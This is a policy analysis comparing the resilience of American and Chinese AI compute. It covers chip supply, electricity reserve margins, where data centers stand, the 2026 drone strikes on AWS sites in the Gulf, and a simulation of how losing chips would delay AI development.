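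If chip production in Taiwan stopped, Chinese firms could no longer replace Ascend chips with Nvidia ones. Over the next two years, China's own fabs would increase the stock of AI chips in the country from the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s to between 2.3 and 3.6 million. Without those fabs, the stock would shrink as chips failed.

Losing its fabs would hurt China much more over a longer period than the early shortfalls suggest. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. One year of such production would equal more than half of today's American stock. If Taiwan's plants were still out of action then, China's fabs would be its best chance of gaining on the United States.

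However, China's fabs probably would not run normally in such a war. They need spare parts, chemicals and maintenance for foreign machines, and the suppliers' governments could block all three. SMIC's output might then fall even if its plants were undamaged. The table's figures for a production halt in Taiwan alone are optimistic for China in this respect.

### Resilience or a second chokepoint

Chinese state media present the domestic chip industry as protection against American pressure. Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* (2026) argues that export controls sped up China's effort to do without American chips, and that the country's AI boom now gives its chipmakers a large home market, which pays for further research. In *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* (2026), the American analyst Bajarin makes the more modest case that China needs only enough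 chips of its own to keep its AI running if foreign supplies end. He thinks China doesn't need to match Nvidia and will accept slower chips and higher power use to secure that supply.

The argument is sound as far as American law is concerned. Washington can stop an Nvidia shipment in a day, but it can affect SMIC only by restricting machines, parts and maintenance, which takes much longer. Even 245,000 H100e a year would more than replace the chips that wear out, so an embargo on finished accelerators would slow the growth of China's program but not shrink it.

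Domestic chip production gives China some protection against an embargo, but not against the loss of a plant. Without rentals, Chinese fabs provide 45 to 75% of the country's new computing power, compared with 8 to 23% if rentals keep growing. Most of this production depends on SMIC for processor dies and CXMT for memory, and neither has a comparable Chinese substitute. The American program relies on Taiwan for a larger share of its new chips, at least 90%, but its suppliers could buy new lithography machines after a disaster, while China's probably could not.

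Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200s therefore makes Chinese firms less dependent on Washington but more dependent on SMIC and CXMT, a drawback missing from the resilience argument. The chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would replace all of Huawei's production for about eight months by Epoch's estimate, or for nearly two and a half years by the low end of IFP's.

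## Electricity: spare capacity in the two grids

The United States has the larger supply of chips, but China has more electricity to spare. That difference affects how many chips would stop if each country lost the same number of power stations. Grid slack protects the chips. It is the generating capacity above peak demand that the grid can deliver where users need it, so it requires both spare power stations and lines with room for their output. Some data centers also have generators on site.

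The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which enforces reliability standards for the grid, measures spare generation with the reserve margin:

reserve margin = (capacity available at peak − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

Each power station counts for what it is expected to produce when demand peaks, which for wind and solar is well below their maximum rated output. Peak demand leaves out demand from customers who have agreed to switch off when asked.

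Suppose two grids each have a peak demand of 100 GW, one with a margin of 15% and the other with 40%, and each loses 20 GW of power stations. The first grid has 95 GW left and is 5 GW short at the peak. The second has 120 GW left, which is 20 GW more than it needs. The first grid is short only while demand exceeds 95 GW, which may be for a few hours on the hottest days.

Real grids always have some stations out of service. If each grid also had 8 GW under repair, the first would be 13 GW short and the second would have 12 GW to spare. Planners set a target margin to cover such breakdowns and extreme weather, so only capacity above that target is spare.

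### American margins

NERC's *2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) divides the United States into 15 regions, all of which exceed their targets. The table shows six of them.

| Region | Peak demand | Reserve margin | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England | 25 GW | 14% | 13% |
| Central Southeast | 42 GW | 19% | 15% |
| PJM (mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest) | 149 GW | 26% | 19% |
| MISO (Midwest and lower Mississippi) | 119 GW | 31% | 15% |
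| California | 54 GW | 56% | 15% |
| Texas | 78 GW | 68% | 14% |

Fortune (2025) puts the typical American margin at 15%. That is close to the usual target, but only New England actually has so little.

The Texas figure exaggerates the state's spare capacity because it includes about 30 GW of solar power and 21 GW of batteries. Without the solar, the margin would be 30%, and once the batteries were also empty it would be 3%. This is a harsh test, because demand usually falls in the evening. PJM and MISO would have margins of about 20% without solar. NERC also lowered its forecast of peak demand in Texas, partly because it expects data centers and other large computing loads to switch off more often at peak times, so part of the state's margin depends on their doing so.

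Margins are thinner in winter. S&P Global reports projected margins of 36% in Texas and 15% in two southeastern regions for the winter of 2025–26.

Analysts disagree about how much spare capacity the American grid has. Murtaugh (2025), in *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US*, reports that Goldman Sachs considered eight of 13 regional grids to be at or below critical levels of spare capacity. Brooks (2026), in *Review of NERC’s 2026 Summer Reliability Assessment*, finds that every region's reserves exceed its target by 5 to 93%. Brooks's figures are higher partly because they include imports that neighboring regions have not guaranteed and projects that are likely to connect. Those imports would help if one region lost power stations, but less if its neighbors had also lost some or faced the same heat wave.

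The outlook beyond 2026 is worse. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) forecasts that summer peak demand in North America will grow by 224 GW in ten years, mostly because of data centers, and that PJM's reserve margin will fall below its target from 2029. These forecasts may overstate demand growth, since some large projects have slowed or failed to appear. But if they are roughly right, losing the same power stations would do more damage in 2030 than today.

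### China's margin

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, including 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). NERC reports an increase of about 58 GW for all of North America in the year to summer 2026, but that figure is roughly what the grid can count on at peak demand, whereas China's is nameplate capacity.

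On average, NERC credits solar with 60% of its nameplate capacity and wind with 20%. At those rates, China's additions would count as about 320 GW, five and a half times the North American increase. The true ratio is probably higher, because the North American increase includes 14 GW in the Southwest, most of which came from a change in NERC's method.

David Fishman, a power consultant in Shanghai, told Fortune that China's national reserve margin has never fallen below 80 to 100%. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026) puts official capacity at the end of 2025 at 3,890 GW, including 1,200 GW of solar and 640 GW of wind. Assuming a peak demand of 1,500 GW, close to the record of July 2025, total capacity exceeds the peak by about 159%, and capacity without solar and wind exceeds it by about 37%.

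| How wind and solar count | China's reserve margin |
|---|---|
| At full nameplate capacity | 159% |
| At NERC's average rates | 93% |
| Wind at NERC's rate, no solar | 45% |
| Neither | 37% |

Fishman's range is therefore reasonable for a sunny afternoon but far too high for the evening. Wind and solar made up 47% of Chinese capacity in 2025 but produced 22% of the electricity, according to China's State Council (2026). Even the lower figures somewhat overstate spare capacity, because they assume that every coal, nuclear and hydroelectric plant can run at full output. Still, China's 45% without solar is well above the figures for PJM and MISO (about 20%) and Texas (about 30%).

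The Chinese figure is a national average, which can hide regional shortages, just as an American average would hide the difference between New England's 14% and Texas's 68%. China has an advantage in spare generation, but some provinces may not share it.

### Waiting for a connection

A new data center also needs permission and equipment to connect to the grid. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large American project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. The estimates include projects with their own power supply, which are often faster than those that wait for the grid. A year's delay costs a 100 MW data center about $550 million over its lifetime, which is more than it would lose if American electricity prices doubled.

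China is not among the ten countries in their model. In Bloomberg's *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*, Fishman calls grid connection "a non-issue in China", while some American utilities tell data centers to expect waits of years. Fishman is also the source for the high Chinese reserve margin, so the two claims are not independent. A short queue may also partly reflect low demand. Ma (2026) points out in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* that China has invested little in data centers compared with the United States.

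Politics can also delay grid connections in the United States. On August 3, 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers waiting to join the state's grid and paused new connections until the audit was finished. According to *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026), the order led ERCOT, the grid's operator, to delay its review of the requests. They totaled 474 GW, more than five times Texas's record demand. In September, Abbott extended the pause to state permits, according to *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (National Law Review, 2026).

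The environmental agency resumed permits in mid-November, but the audit continues. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that ERCOT plans to present its findings on December 10. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19, 2027, and has promised her own pause until the legislature passes new rules. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* says this pause could last several months, because the legislature's session runs until May.

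The pause is less damaging than the 474 GW of demand suggests. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that Thomas Gleeson, chairman of the state's utility commission, expects much of that demand never to arrive. Zeitlin cites a count of 25 GW of projects already under construction, which the pause may not affect.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that one OpenAI data center ran about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 MW. Each chip is worth about 2.5 H100s, so one gigawatt runs about 1.25 million H100e. At that rate, the 25 GW of projects under construction in Texas could run about 31 million H100e if they were all for AI, more than the whole American stock in mid-2026. A pause of a few months would therefore do little harm before 2028, but it does show that a region with the country's highest reserve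 margin can still refuse new data centers.

### Replacing lost capacity

If power stations are lost, how long the shortage lasts depends partly on who can make new equipment. Coal, gas and nuclear plants need large turbines, and every power station and big data center needs transformers to change the voltage. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order. The United States has one of the world's three leading makers of large gas turbines, GE Vernova, but imports most of its largest transformers. China makes nearly all its own transformers and the steam turbines for its coal and nuclear plants. It is weaker at making large gas turbines but relies on them much less than the United States does.

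The capacity a country installs in a year roughly indicates how much equipment its suppliers can deliver, because every new power station needs transformers. China installed 543 GW of new capacity in 2025, about 109 GW of it neither wind nor solar. In North America, developers plan only 53 GW of new gas-fired capacity over the next ten years, according to NERC, although faster approval programs will add more. At least 390 of nearly 900 transmission projects there are already late, some because of equipment shortages.

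Replacing 20 GW of capacity at peak would take all the capacity North America adds in four to five months, but only what China adds in about three weeks. These figures compare the size of the effort and don't predict how soon power would be restored, because the stations that open in any month were begun years earlier and most of them cannot be moved to the region that needs them. Still, a country with many projects near completion can postpone retirements, reroute equipment and fill part of a gap much sooner than a country with few.

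The United States could also buy from allied manufacturers after a disaster, unless war had disrupted shipping. It would have to compete with its own data center developers, who need the same transformers and often the same turbines. The federal government could give the grid priority, but this would delay new data centers even in undamaged regions.

### From lost gigawatts to lost months

Suppose an American region and a Chinese region each have 100 GW of peak demand. The American region has a 20% margin in the evening, like PJM or MISO, and the Chinese region has the national margin of 45%. If each loses 30 GW of power stations, the American region is 10 GW short, while the Chinese region still has 15 GW to spare and can keep all its data centers running.

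The number of American chips that would stop depends on how the power shortage is shared. If every customer in the region shared the 10 GW shortage equally, data centers would lose a tenth of their supply. If data centers bore all of it, 12.5 million H100e would stop, over half the American stock. Texas has chosen to cut off data centers before households. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, sets curtailment rules for new users that need 75 MW or more, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), and Kern reports that these users must accept being cut off in an emergency.

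An evening shortage would do far less damage than you might expect from that number. If the chips stopped for four hours a day over two months, the United States would lose about 0.3 million H100e-years of computing. In the low case for a halt in Taiwan, it would lose almost 6 million in the first year. Only a shortage around the clock would cause a comparable loss, about 2 million H100e-years over the same two months.

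The loss of spare capacity also delays new data centers, which may hurt the American program more. Each gigawatt they lose leaves 1.25 million H100e without power. That is about one month of American chip deliveries at the low estimate of 14 million H100e a year, or 12 days at the high estimate of 37 million. The United States could therefore lose up to a month of growth per gigawatt until it found another supply. China would lose almost nothing as long as the lost gigawatts came out of its surplus.

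This conclusion depends more on spare capacity than on the speed of rebuilding. A loss of power supply in Texas on a sunny afternoon might not stop any chips, while a large enough loss in a poorly connected Chinese province would stop some. The American disadvantage is greatest in regions where the reserve margin is close to its target and data centers are growing fastest.

### Distance, efficiency and unused power

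Much of China's wind and solar power is in the north and west, far from the big coastal cities. Long-distance lines partly make up for this. S&P Global reports that China operates 46 ultra-high-voltage lines, which carry power over long distances with small losses, and can send 370 GW between provinces. That is about a quarter of national peak demand. A coastal province that lost many of its own power stations might still be unable to import enough for all its customers.

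For AI alone, however, the transmission lines have ample room. Beijing also wants to move electricity demand closer to supply. According to Ma, China's energy plan for 2026 to 2030 explicitly links data centers to green power, apparently to use up surplus renewable energy. If the plan works, more Chinese data centers will be near spare generation, but they will also depend more on the weather unless they stay connected to other power plants.

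Chinese chips need more power for the same work. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend chips, used about 2.3 times as much power per unit of arithmetic as Nvidia's GB200 system. At that rate, the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would draw about 1.6 GW, compared with 0.7 GW for GB200s. The extra 0.9 GW is about as much as China added to its peak capacity per day in 2025. It would raise data center operators' electricity bills but use almost none of the country's spare capacity.

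China's AI program also needs little power in total. The 1.8 million H100e inside the country would draw 1.4 GW if they were all as efficient as GB200s, and 3.3 GW if they were all as inefficient as CloudMatrix. Even the higher figure is 0.2% of China's peak demand. The American stock of 23 million H100e would draw at least 18 GW, or a little over 2% of the combined peak demand of the 15 regions.

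Because China's program is so small, a power shortage would hurt it badly if it did reach the data centers. Losing 1 GW would stop about 5% of American AI chips but 30 to 70% of those in China. The United States is therefore more exposed than China to a loss of power stations, but less exposed to a loss of power at the data centers. Beijing could reduce its risk by giving data centers priority, since they would need only about 3 GW out of 1,500.

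Bloomberg reports that China is likely to have spare electricity capacity equal to more than three times the demand of all the world's data centers. China has too few chips to use most of that capacity for AI, even if no power were lost. The surplus helps keep its existing chips running and lets it connect new ones quickly, but it does little to close the gap in computing power with the United States.

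### Gas plants at American data centers

Many American developers are building their own power stations, usually gas-fired, because of the wait for a grid connection. Kern finds that the Texas projects going ahead tend to have their own power and a customer. The state may encourage this further, since Abbott proposed that data centers bring generating capacity to offset their demand. Developers can bear the extra cost because, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures, a company that pays twice the usual price for power is still better off if it starts a year earlier.

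These plants help when the grid is short of power. They keep running if distant power stations or lines fail, and their owners don't have to compete with households for electricity. Most large data centers already have backup generators, usually diesel, for short interruptions. In one incident in the eastern United States, data centers and similar users reduced their demand on the grid by about 1,500 MW, mainly by switching to backup supplies, according to NERC. A gas plant built for continuous use can run for much longer than a diesel generator with a limited tank.

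A data center without a grid connection cannot draw on a shared reserve. Suppose it needs 1 GW and has five turbines of 250 MW each. Its margin is 25%, about the same as PJM's in summer. If two turbines fail, it has only three quarters of the power it needs, whereas a grid with 100 GW of demand and a 15% margin could lose the same 500 MW and still have 14.5 GW to spare. The owner can buy more turbines, but the makers have full order books, and each extra turbine leaves fewer for other data centers and for the grid.

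Data centers' on-site gas plants also share a fuel with the grid, so an interruption to gas deliveries could stop both these plants and the grid's. NERC warns that American power generation increasingly relies on gas and that retiring older plants reduces the amount of fuel stored at power stations. New England's gas supply is already a concern in extreme winters. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend using solar and wind farms to power data centers until they can connect to the grid. This would avoid the shared risk but require batteries or another backup.

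An on-site gas plant reduces an American data center's exposure to power loss most when the data center also stays connected to the grid, because the chips can keep running if either supply fails locally. If the gas plant replaces the grid connection, the data center is less vulnerable to the loss of power stations elsewhere but more vulnerable to a breakdown on its own site or a gas shortage. Fuel shortages are less of a problem in China because most of its thermal plants burn coal, which they can stockpile next to the boilers.

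## Where the data centers stand

A power plant on site doesn't help if something destroys the data center itself. How likely that is, and whom the loss would hurt, depends partly on three aspects of location: how much of a program's capacity sits in a few places (concentration), how far those places are from the rival's forces (reach), and whose territory they are on (jurisdiction). Jurisdiction determines whose law applies and which country an attacker would be attacking.

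A program's data centers can be well placed in one respect and badly placed in another. A huge campus in the American Midwest puts many chips in one place, but it is far from Chinese forces and under American law. Replacing it with ten small sites in the Persian Gulf states would spread the chips out, but they would be close to Iran and subject to other countries' laws.

### How much sits in the largest campuses

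Epoch AI tracks large AI data centers and counts neighboring buildings with the same owner or operator as one site. Its database covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, which is the power the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling. The five largest sites are all in the United States and together have 4.4 GW, or 28% of the total.

The five largest sites have a smaller share of all AI computing than of the total in Epoch AI's database, which leaves out many smaller sites and most that opened before 2024. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026. If computing capacity is distributed like power, the five sites have about 13% of the world total (28% × 46%). That is about 18% of American capacity, since the United States has received about 72% of the world's AI computing power. Using Epoch's 90%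 range for its coverage (30 to 79%), the share of American capacity would be 12 to 31%. By the same method, the largest campus alone has about 5% of American capacity.

That campus's share is probably rising. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the world's stock of AI chips takes almost nine months to double. If both trends continued, the largest site's share of the world total would grow by about a quarter each year.

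The better-known figures on the concentration of American data centers mostly describe ordinary cloud computing. TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest* puts nearly 12% of the capacity of the world's largest cloud companies in Northern Virginia. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, gives an estimate that 70% of global internet traffic passes through the area. Neither figure measures AI accelerators. Virginia has only seven of the 99 sites in Epoch's database, while Texas has 15.

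Concentration also makes a data center's defenses easier to justify. Epoch estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. An owner with that much invested in one place can afford guards, stronger buildings and perhaps air defenses, which would be too expensive for fifty small sites. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cautions that such measures may still fail against sustained attacks by cheap drones.

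### China's move west

In 2022 China launched its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" policy, which shifts computing work from the crowded east, where most users are, to western provinces with more land and cheaper power. Hanso (2025), writing for an Estonian defense think tank, reports that in 2023 China had 14 national supercomputing centers, 633 large or very large data centers and 60 data centers built for AI, which the Chinese call "intelligent computing" centers.

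China therefore has plenty of data centers, but its AI sites of known size are small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American campus, or about 100,000 H100e against almost 1.5 million. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in the same region, forming what would be one of the largest known clusters of Huawei chips. At about 0.5 H100e each, 160,000 chips would provide about 80,000 H100e. The schedule depends on Huawei's output, since that many chips would be half of all the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

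China's AI program may be just as concentrated in its largest data center as the American program is. The Huawei center's 100,000 H100e are nearly 6% of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted inside China in spring 2026, while the largest American campus has about 5% of the American total. The Chinese share is a little lower if the country's stock has grown since then, and higher if China has a larger, unmeasured site.

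China's AI computing could become much more concentrated if its plans succeed. The DeepSeek project is eventually meant to draw about a gigawatt. If its chips were as efficient as Huawei's CloudMatrix system, a gigawatt would run the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s, equal to 30% of all the chips in China in spring 2026.

Public data on Chinese capacity are too poor to settle the matter. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) gives an official total of 788 exaflops for June 2025, counted in 16-bit operations (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops). That is about 800,000 H100e. The official speech cited earlier put the total at the end of the year at 1,590 exaflops but did not specify the type of operation. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, capacity doubled in six months and was 53% above what the research firm IDC had projected. If it is for 8-bit operations, capacity hardly grew at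 all. Both are hard to believe, and officials may have changed what they counted. The 2025 target for the western computing policy, which Hanso gives as 300 exaflops, doesn't resolve this either, because it refers to 32-bit operations, which accelerators perform much more slowly.

National totals also do not show how much of the capacity has actually moved west. Epoch can compare satellite images of American sites with building and air-quality permits, but many other countries do not publish such documents. Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad to make its coverage more balanced, but most of the sites in its database are still American.

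### Capacity on foreign soil

American companies also build data centers abroad, partly because users get faster responses when the chips are nearby, as Brookings explains. Foreign governments attract data centers with cheap energy, quick approval and money. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

Nobody has published the share of American AI capacity that is abroad, but customs data give a rough upper limit. If 72% of the world's AI computing power went to the United States and about 10% to China, other countries received 18%, or nearly 6 million H100e by mid-2026. Even if the American program used all the capacity in those other countries, a fifth of its total would be abroad. The real share must be lower, because European, Asian and Gulf companies use some of these chips and Chinese companies rent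 others.

The amount abroad is growing, though more slowly than the amount at home. The share of new computing power that went to countries other than the United States fell from 28% in 2025 to 22% in the first half of 2026. But the world added about 12 million H100e in that half year, roughly as many as in all of 2025, so the pace of shipments to these countries rose, from about 3.4 million in a year to about 2.6 million in six months.

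Before the American rule of November 2026, the Chinese program relied more heavily on data centers abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that it rented 36% of its capacity outside China, mostly in a single region.

Brookings warns that host countries could gain leverage over the United States if much of its AI industry came to depend on them, and compares this with American dependence on Taiwan. The United States currently depends much less on foreign hosts, which together have at most a fifth of its installed accelerators, than on Taiwan, which supplies at least 90% of its new ones. The risk would grow if delays at home led companies to build the largest new campuses abroad.

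### The strikes in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli campaign against it, and both Gulf states host American bases.

Accounts differ on how many facilities the drones hit directly. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that the strikes hit three, but also quotes Amazon's statement that drones "directly struck" two in the Emirates and that a strike close to the third, in Bahrain, damaged it. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a drone that had been shot down. The best count is therefore three damaged facilities, two of them hit directly. The uncertainty about Bahrain also weakens a claim by Iranian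 state media, cited by Brookings, that Iran had targeted the facility there for its support of the American military.

AWS reported damage to the buildings and their power supply, and further damage from the water used to put out fires, according to Fortune (2026). About 60 of its services in the region were disrupted.

Amazon first expected to restore connections within hours, then warned that recovery would take "at least a day", 404 Media reported. By March 3 it was telling customers to expect a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

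Six months later, much of the damage remained. AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers separate enough that one group can fail without the others. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). It was still working on the other two Emirati zones. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the outage there will probably last most of a year or longer.

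Customers were often back in service long before the buildings were, because most had moved to other regions before AWS gave up on recovering the data. AWS admitted that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its backup arrangements could withstand, so the zones there gave less protection than they were designed to give. Such arrangements work well against accidents, which rarely affect two zones together, but a war can damage several at once.

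The case is only indirect evidence about AI training, because the Gulf facilities ran ordinary cloud services for customers such as banks and payment companies. A bank needs relatively few servers, so any region with some spare capacity can host it. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of linked accelerators, and few other campuses would have that many free. But developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and if they keep a recent copy elsewhere, they lose only the work done since then. Some AWS customers permanently lost data, although they could easily replace the lost capacity. An AI developer would probably keep most of its work but struggle to find enough capacity to continue.

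The strikes also did not test a large AI campus, which has denser equipment, more cooling and perhaps better defenses. After an attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, Iran declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Clancy and Naugle report that Iran also threatened to destroy a $30 billion AI data center in the Emirates but had not done so. The Emirates have since considered putting data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

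### A rented cluster in Malaysia

The facilities in the Gulf had an American owner, stood on Emirati or Bahraini territory, and had many local users. These roles are even harder to separate for the clusters that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia. Suppose a Singaporean company owns a data center in Malaysia with 100,000 H100e of Nvidia chips, ByteDance rents all of them, and an explosion destroys the building.

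| Party | Its connection to the cluster | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Rents the chips | The use of 100,000 H100e until it finds others |
| Singaporean company | Owns the chips and the building | Its investment and the rent, minus any insurance |
| Nvidia | Designed and sold the chips | Nothing, and it may receive a new order |
| Malaysia | Has the cluster on its territory | Possibly lives, jobs and future investment |

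China's AI program would lose computing power equal to about 3.6% of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate. The American program would lose none, although American engineers designed the chips.

If the explosion was an attack by another state, however, that state attacked Malaysia. China would have lost computing power without an attack on its territory or property. It could protest on behalf of ByteDance, but it would have a much weaker case for retaliation than if the cluster had been in Inner Mongolia. Malaysia would have the strongest case for retaliation, even though the lost computing power was not its own.

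When a Chinese company rents chips from an American owner, the same chips could appear in both countries' totals. ChinaTalk calls a cluster that ByteDance uses through Oracle in Malaysia the biggest variable in its estimate of rented capacity. Any chips that Oracle owns there count as American in Epoch AI's ownership data and as Chinese in ChinaTalk's estimate. ChinaTalk's method is the right one for measuring a loss of AI capability, because it counts chips by user, and the user is the one who has to stop working if they are lost.

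A data center's user can change while its chips stay in place. If the November rule led the operator to replace ByteDance with an American company, China would lose nothing in the same explosion, and the United States would lose about 0.4% of its 23 million H100e.

Washington therefore has little reason to attack such a cluster, because it can take the chips away from ByteDance by law and leave them intact for an American customer. Beijing has no reason to attack while ByteDance is using the chips, and only a weak one afterwards. The Modern War Institute's analysts find it hard to imagine a direct Chinese attack on Malaysia, but think that in a regional conflict Beijing might use diplomatic pressure or other coercion to deny American firms access to data centers there. Malaysia's own government could also close the cluster or decide who may use it.

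Which government has jurisdiction over the rented clusters in Southeast Asia therefore matters more than who could strike them. China could lose access to all of them without an attack, and American companies that took over the leases would depend on the same host governments.

### How much protection distance gives

American data centers are larger than Chinese ones, and the largest American campus has about 14 times the capacity of the Huawei center. China has fewer very large AI sites, but it had hundreds of big data centers in 2023, and its AI chips may be spread over many of them.

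China's data centers are closer to rival forces than America's are. The United States has bases in Japan and South Korea, not far from China's eastern coast, and China has nothing comparable near North America. In a war over Taiwan, American ships and aircraft would already be in the region, while Chinese forces would have to cross the Pacific to attack the American mainland with anything but their longest-range weapons.

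The move west reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it. A data center in the far west can be more than a thousand kilometers from the coast, which gives China's air defenses more time to respond and puts it beyond the reach of shorter-range weapons. Inner Mongolia offers less of this protection, because the eastern part of its populated south is only a few hundred kilometers from Beijing. Cheap power and land seem to explain the choice of provinces better than defense does.

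Borders may protect both countries' data centers more than distance does. The Modern War Institute expects most American and Chinese data centers to be on home soil and thinks this gives them a degree of protection "from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". An attacker would have to bomb the mainland of a nuclear power, whether the data center was 500 or 10,000 kilometers away. Distance gives the United States an extra advantage mainly in a war where one side has already decided to risk such an attack.

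Balents doubts that American soil offers such safety and argues that an enemy willing to strike data centers abroad has no reason to stop at the American coast. The Gulf strikes are poor evidence for this, because Iran's drones had to travel only a few hundred kilometers to targets in small neighboring states. Her argument is stronger for sabotage and cyberattacks, which don't require long-range weapons. Distance offers little protection against these, and how much capacity sits at one site matters more. Losing the largest American campus would idle almost 1.5 million H100e, over 80% of what all of China had at home in spring 2026, though the United States would still have about 95% of its own capacity.

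Distance also protects only the part of the American program that is in the United States. New campuses in the Gulf would make the program less concentrated, but they would be within range of Iran, which has already shown that it will attack American data centers.

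## How timing and adaptation change who loses more

Distance and borders affect how likely a country is to lose data centers. How far the loss would set back its AI program depends partly on when it happens and how the country uses its remaining chips. A 2026 simulation estimates both effects for the United States and China, measuring a loss by how long it delays the development of an AI system of a given capability.

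### How the simulation works

The simulation starts from a goal, defined as an amount of "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better software halves the arithmetic needed for a given performance, effective compute doubles without any new chips. The goals stand for AI that outperforms human AI researchers and for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

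The author next projects each country's computing power without an attack, taking world growth from an existing forecast and dividing it between countries. China's share starts at about 14%, a figure that comes from comparing ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e with the chips sold worldwide. The author lowers it to 9% by the date of the attack, expecting Washington to have closed off some of China's imports, smuggling and rentals by then.

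The estimates of software progress come from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, more chips let researchers run more experiments, and better AI systems increasingly design and run the experiments themselves. Losing chips therefore leaves less computing power for training and also slows software progress.

The simulation represents an attack as a second growth path with fewer chips, and the delay is how much later that path reaches the goal. The runs differ in the share of installed chips lost, whether chip production also stops, whether the destruction continues, and whether the government pools the surviving chips.

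### One loss or a lasting one

A one-time loss of 50 to 90% of installed chips causes little delay in the simulation, because most of the chips that will matter haven't been made yet. The longest delay from halting chip supply is nearly ten times as long. But a halt causes less delay as the country nears its goal, because it has already installed most of the chips it needs.

Suppose a program's chip stock would have grown 2.6-fold a year, as the world's did in the year to mid-2026, and that its only goal is to reach a certain number of chips.

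| When the goal was due | Delay if 90% of installed chips are lost once | Delay if 90% of deliveries stop | Delay if both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 3 months | 7 months | 13 months | 29 months |
| In 1 year | 4 months | 24 months | 29 months |
| In 3 years | less than a month | 28 months | 29 months |

A program might have one unit of chips and expect to have 2.6 in a year. If it lost 0.9 units at the start but deliveries continued as planned, it would have 1.7 units after a year and reach 2.6 less than four months later. If it kept its chips but received only a tenth of its planned deliveries, it would take almost three years to reach 2.6 units.

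When both happen, the program has a tenth of its planned chips at every date, and tenfold growth takes 29 months whether the goal is near or far. The simulation has the same pattern. Combining the two losses adds little to the longest delay, but the delay shrinks more slowly as the goal approaches. The longest delays for the separate losses differ only fourfold in the table, probably because the table leaves out software.

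The most extreme scenario adds the ongoing destruction of 90% of new chips. Because production is also down to a tenth, only about 1% of the planned supply comes into use. By the table's method, a goal due in one year would be almost five years late. The simulation itself produces delays of roughly one to five years.

An attack in the last year before superintelligence would cause a delay of at most three years. By then AI systems would do most of the research, and software could improve very fast. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that the first year after AI takes over AI research would bring progress equivalent to a millionfold increase in computing power. At that pace, software would make up for a tenfold shortage of chips in two months.

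It wouldn't keep that pace, because the research needs chips too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development and assumes that progress rises with the square root of the computing power spent on research. A country that lost 90% of its research chips would then work at about a third of its former speed. Its last year of research would take a little over three years, a delay of about two years, even if it never replaced a chip. This fits the three-year limit, though both results depend on guesses about AI systems that nobody has built.

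### The claimed asymmetry

The simulation's author argues that China is in a much worse position to attempt such an attack than the United States. To cause a similar setback, China would have to destroy more sites, farther from home, with forces less able to reach them. It would also damage its own chip supply, since Chinese firms rely on many of the same Nvidia chips, and an American counterattack could leave it further behind.

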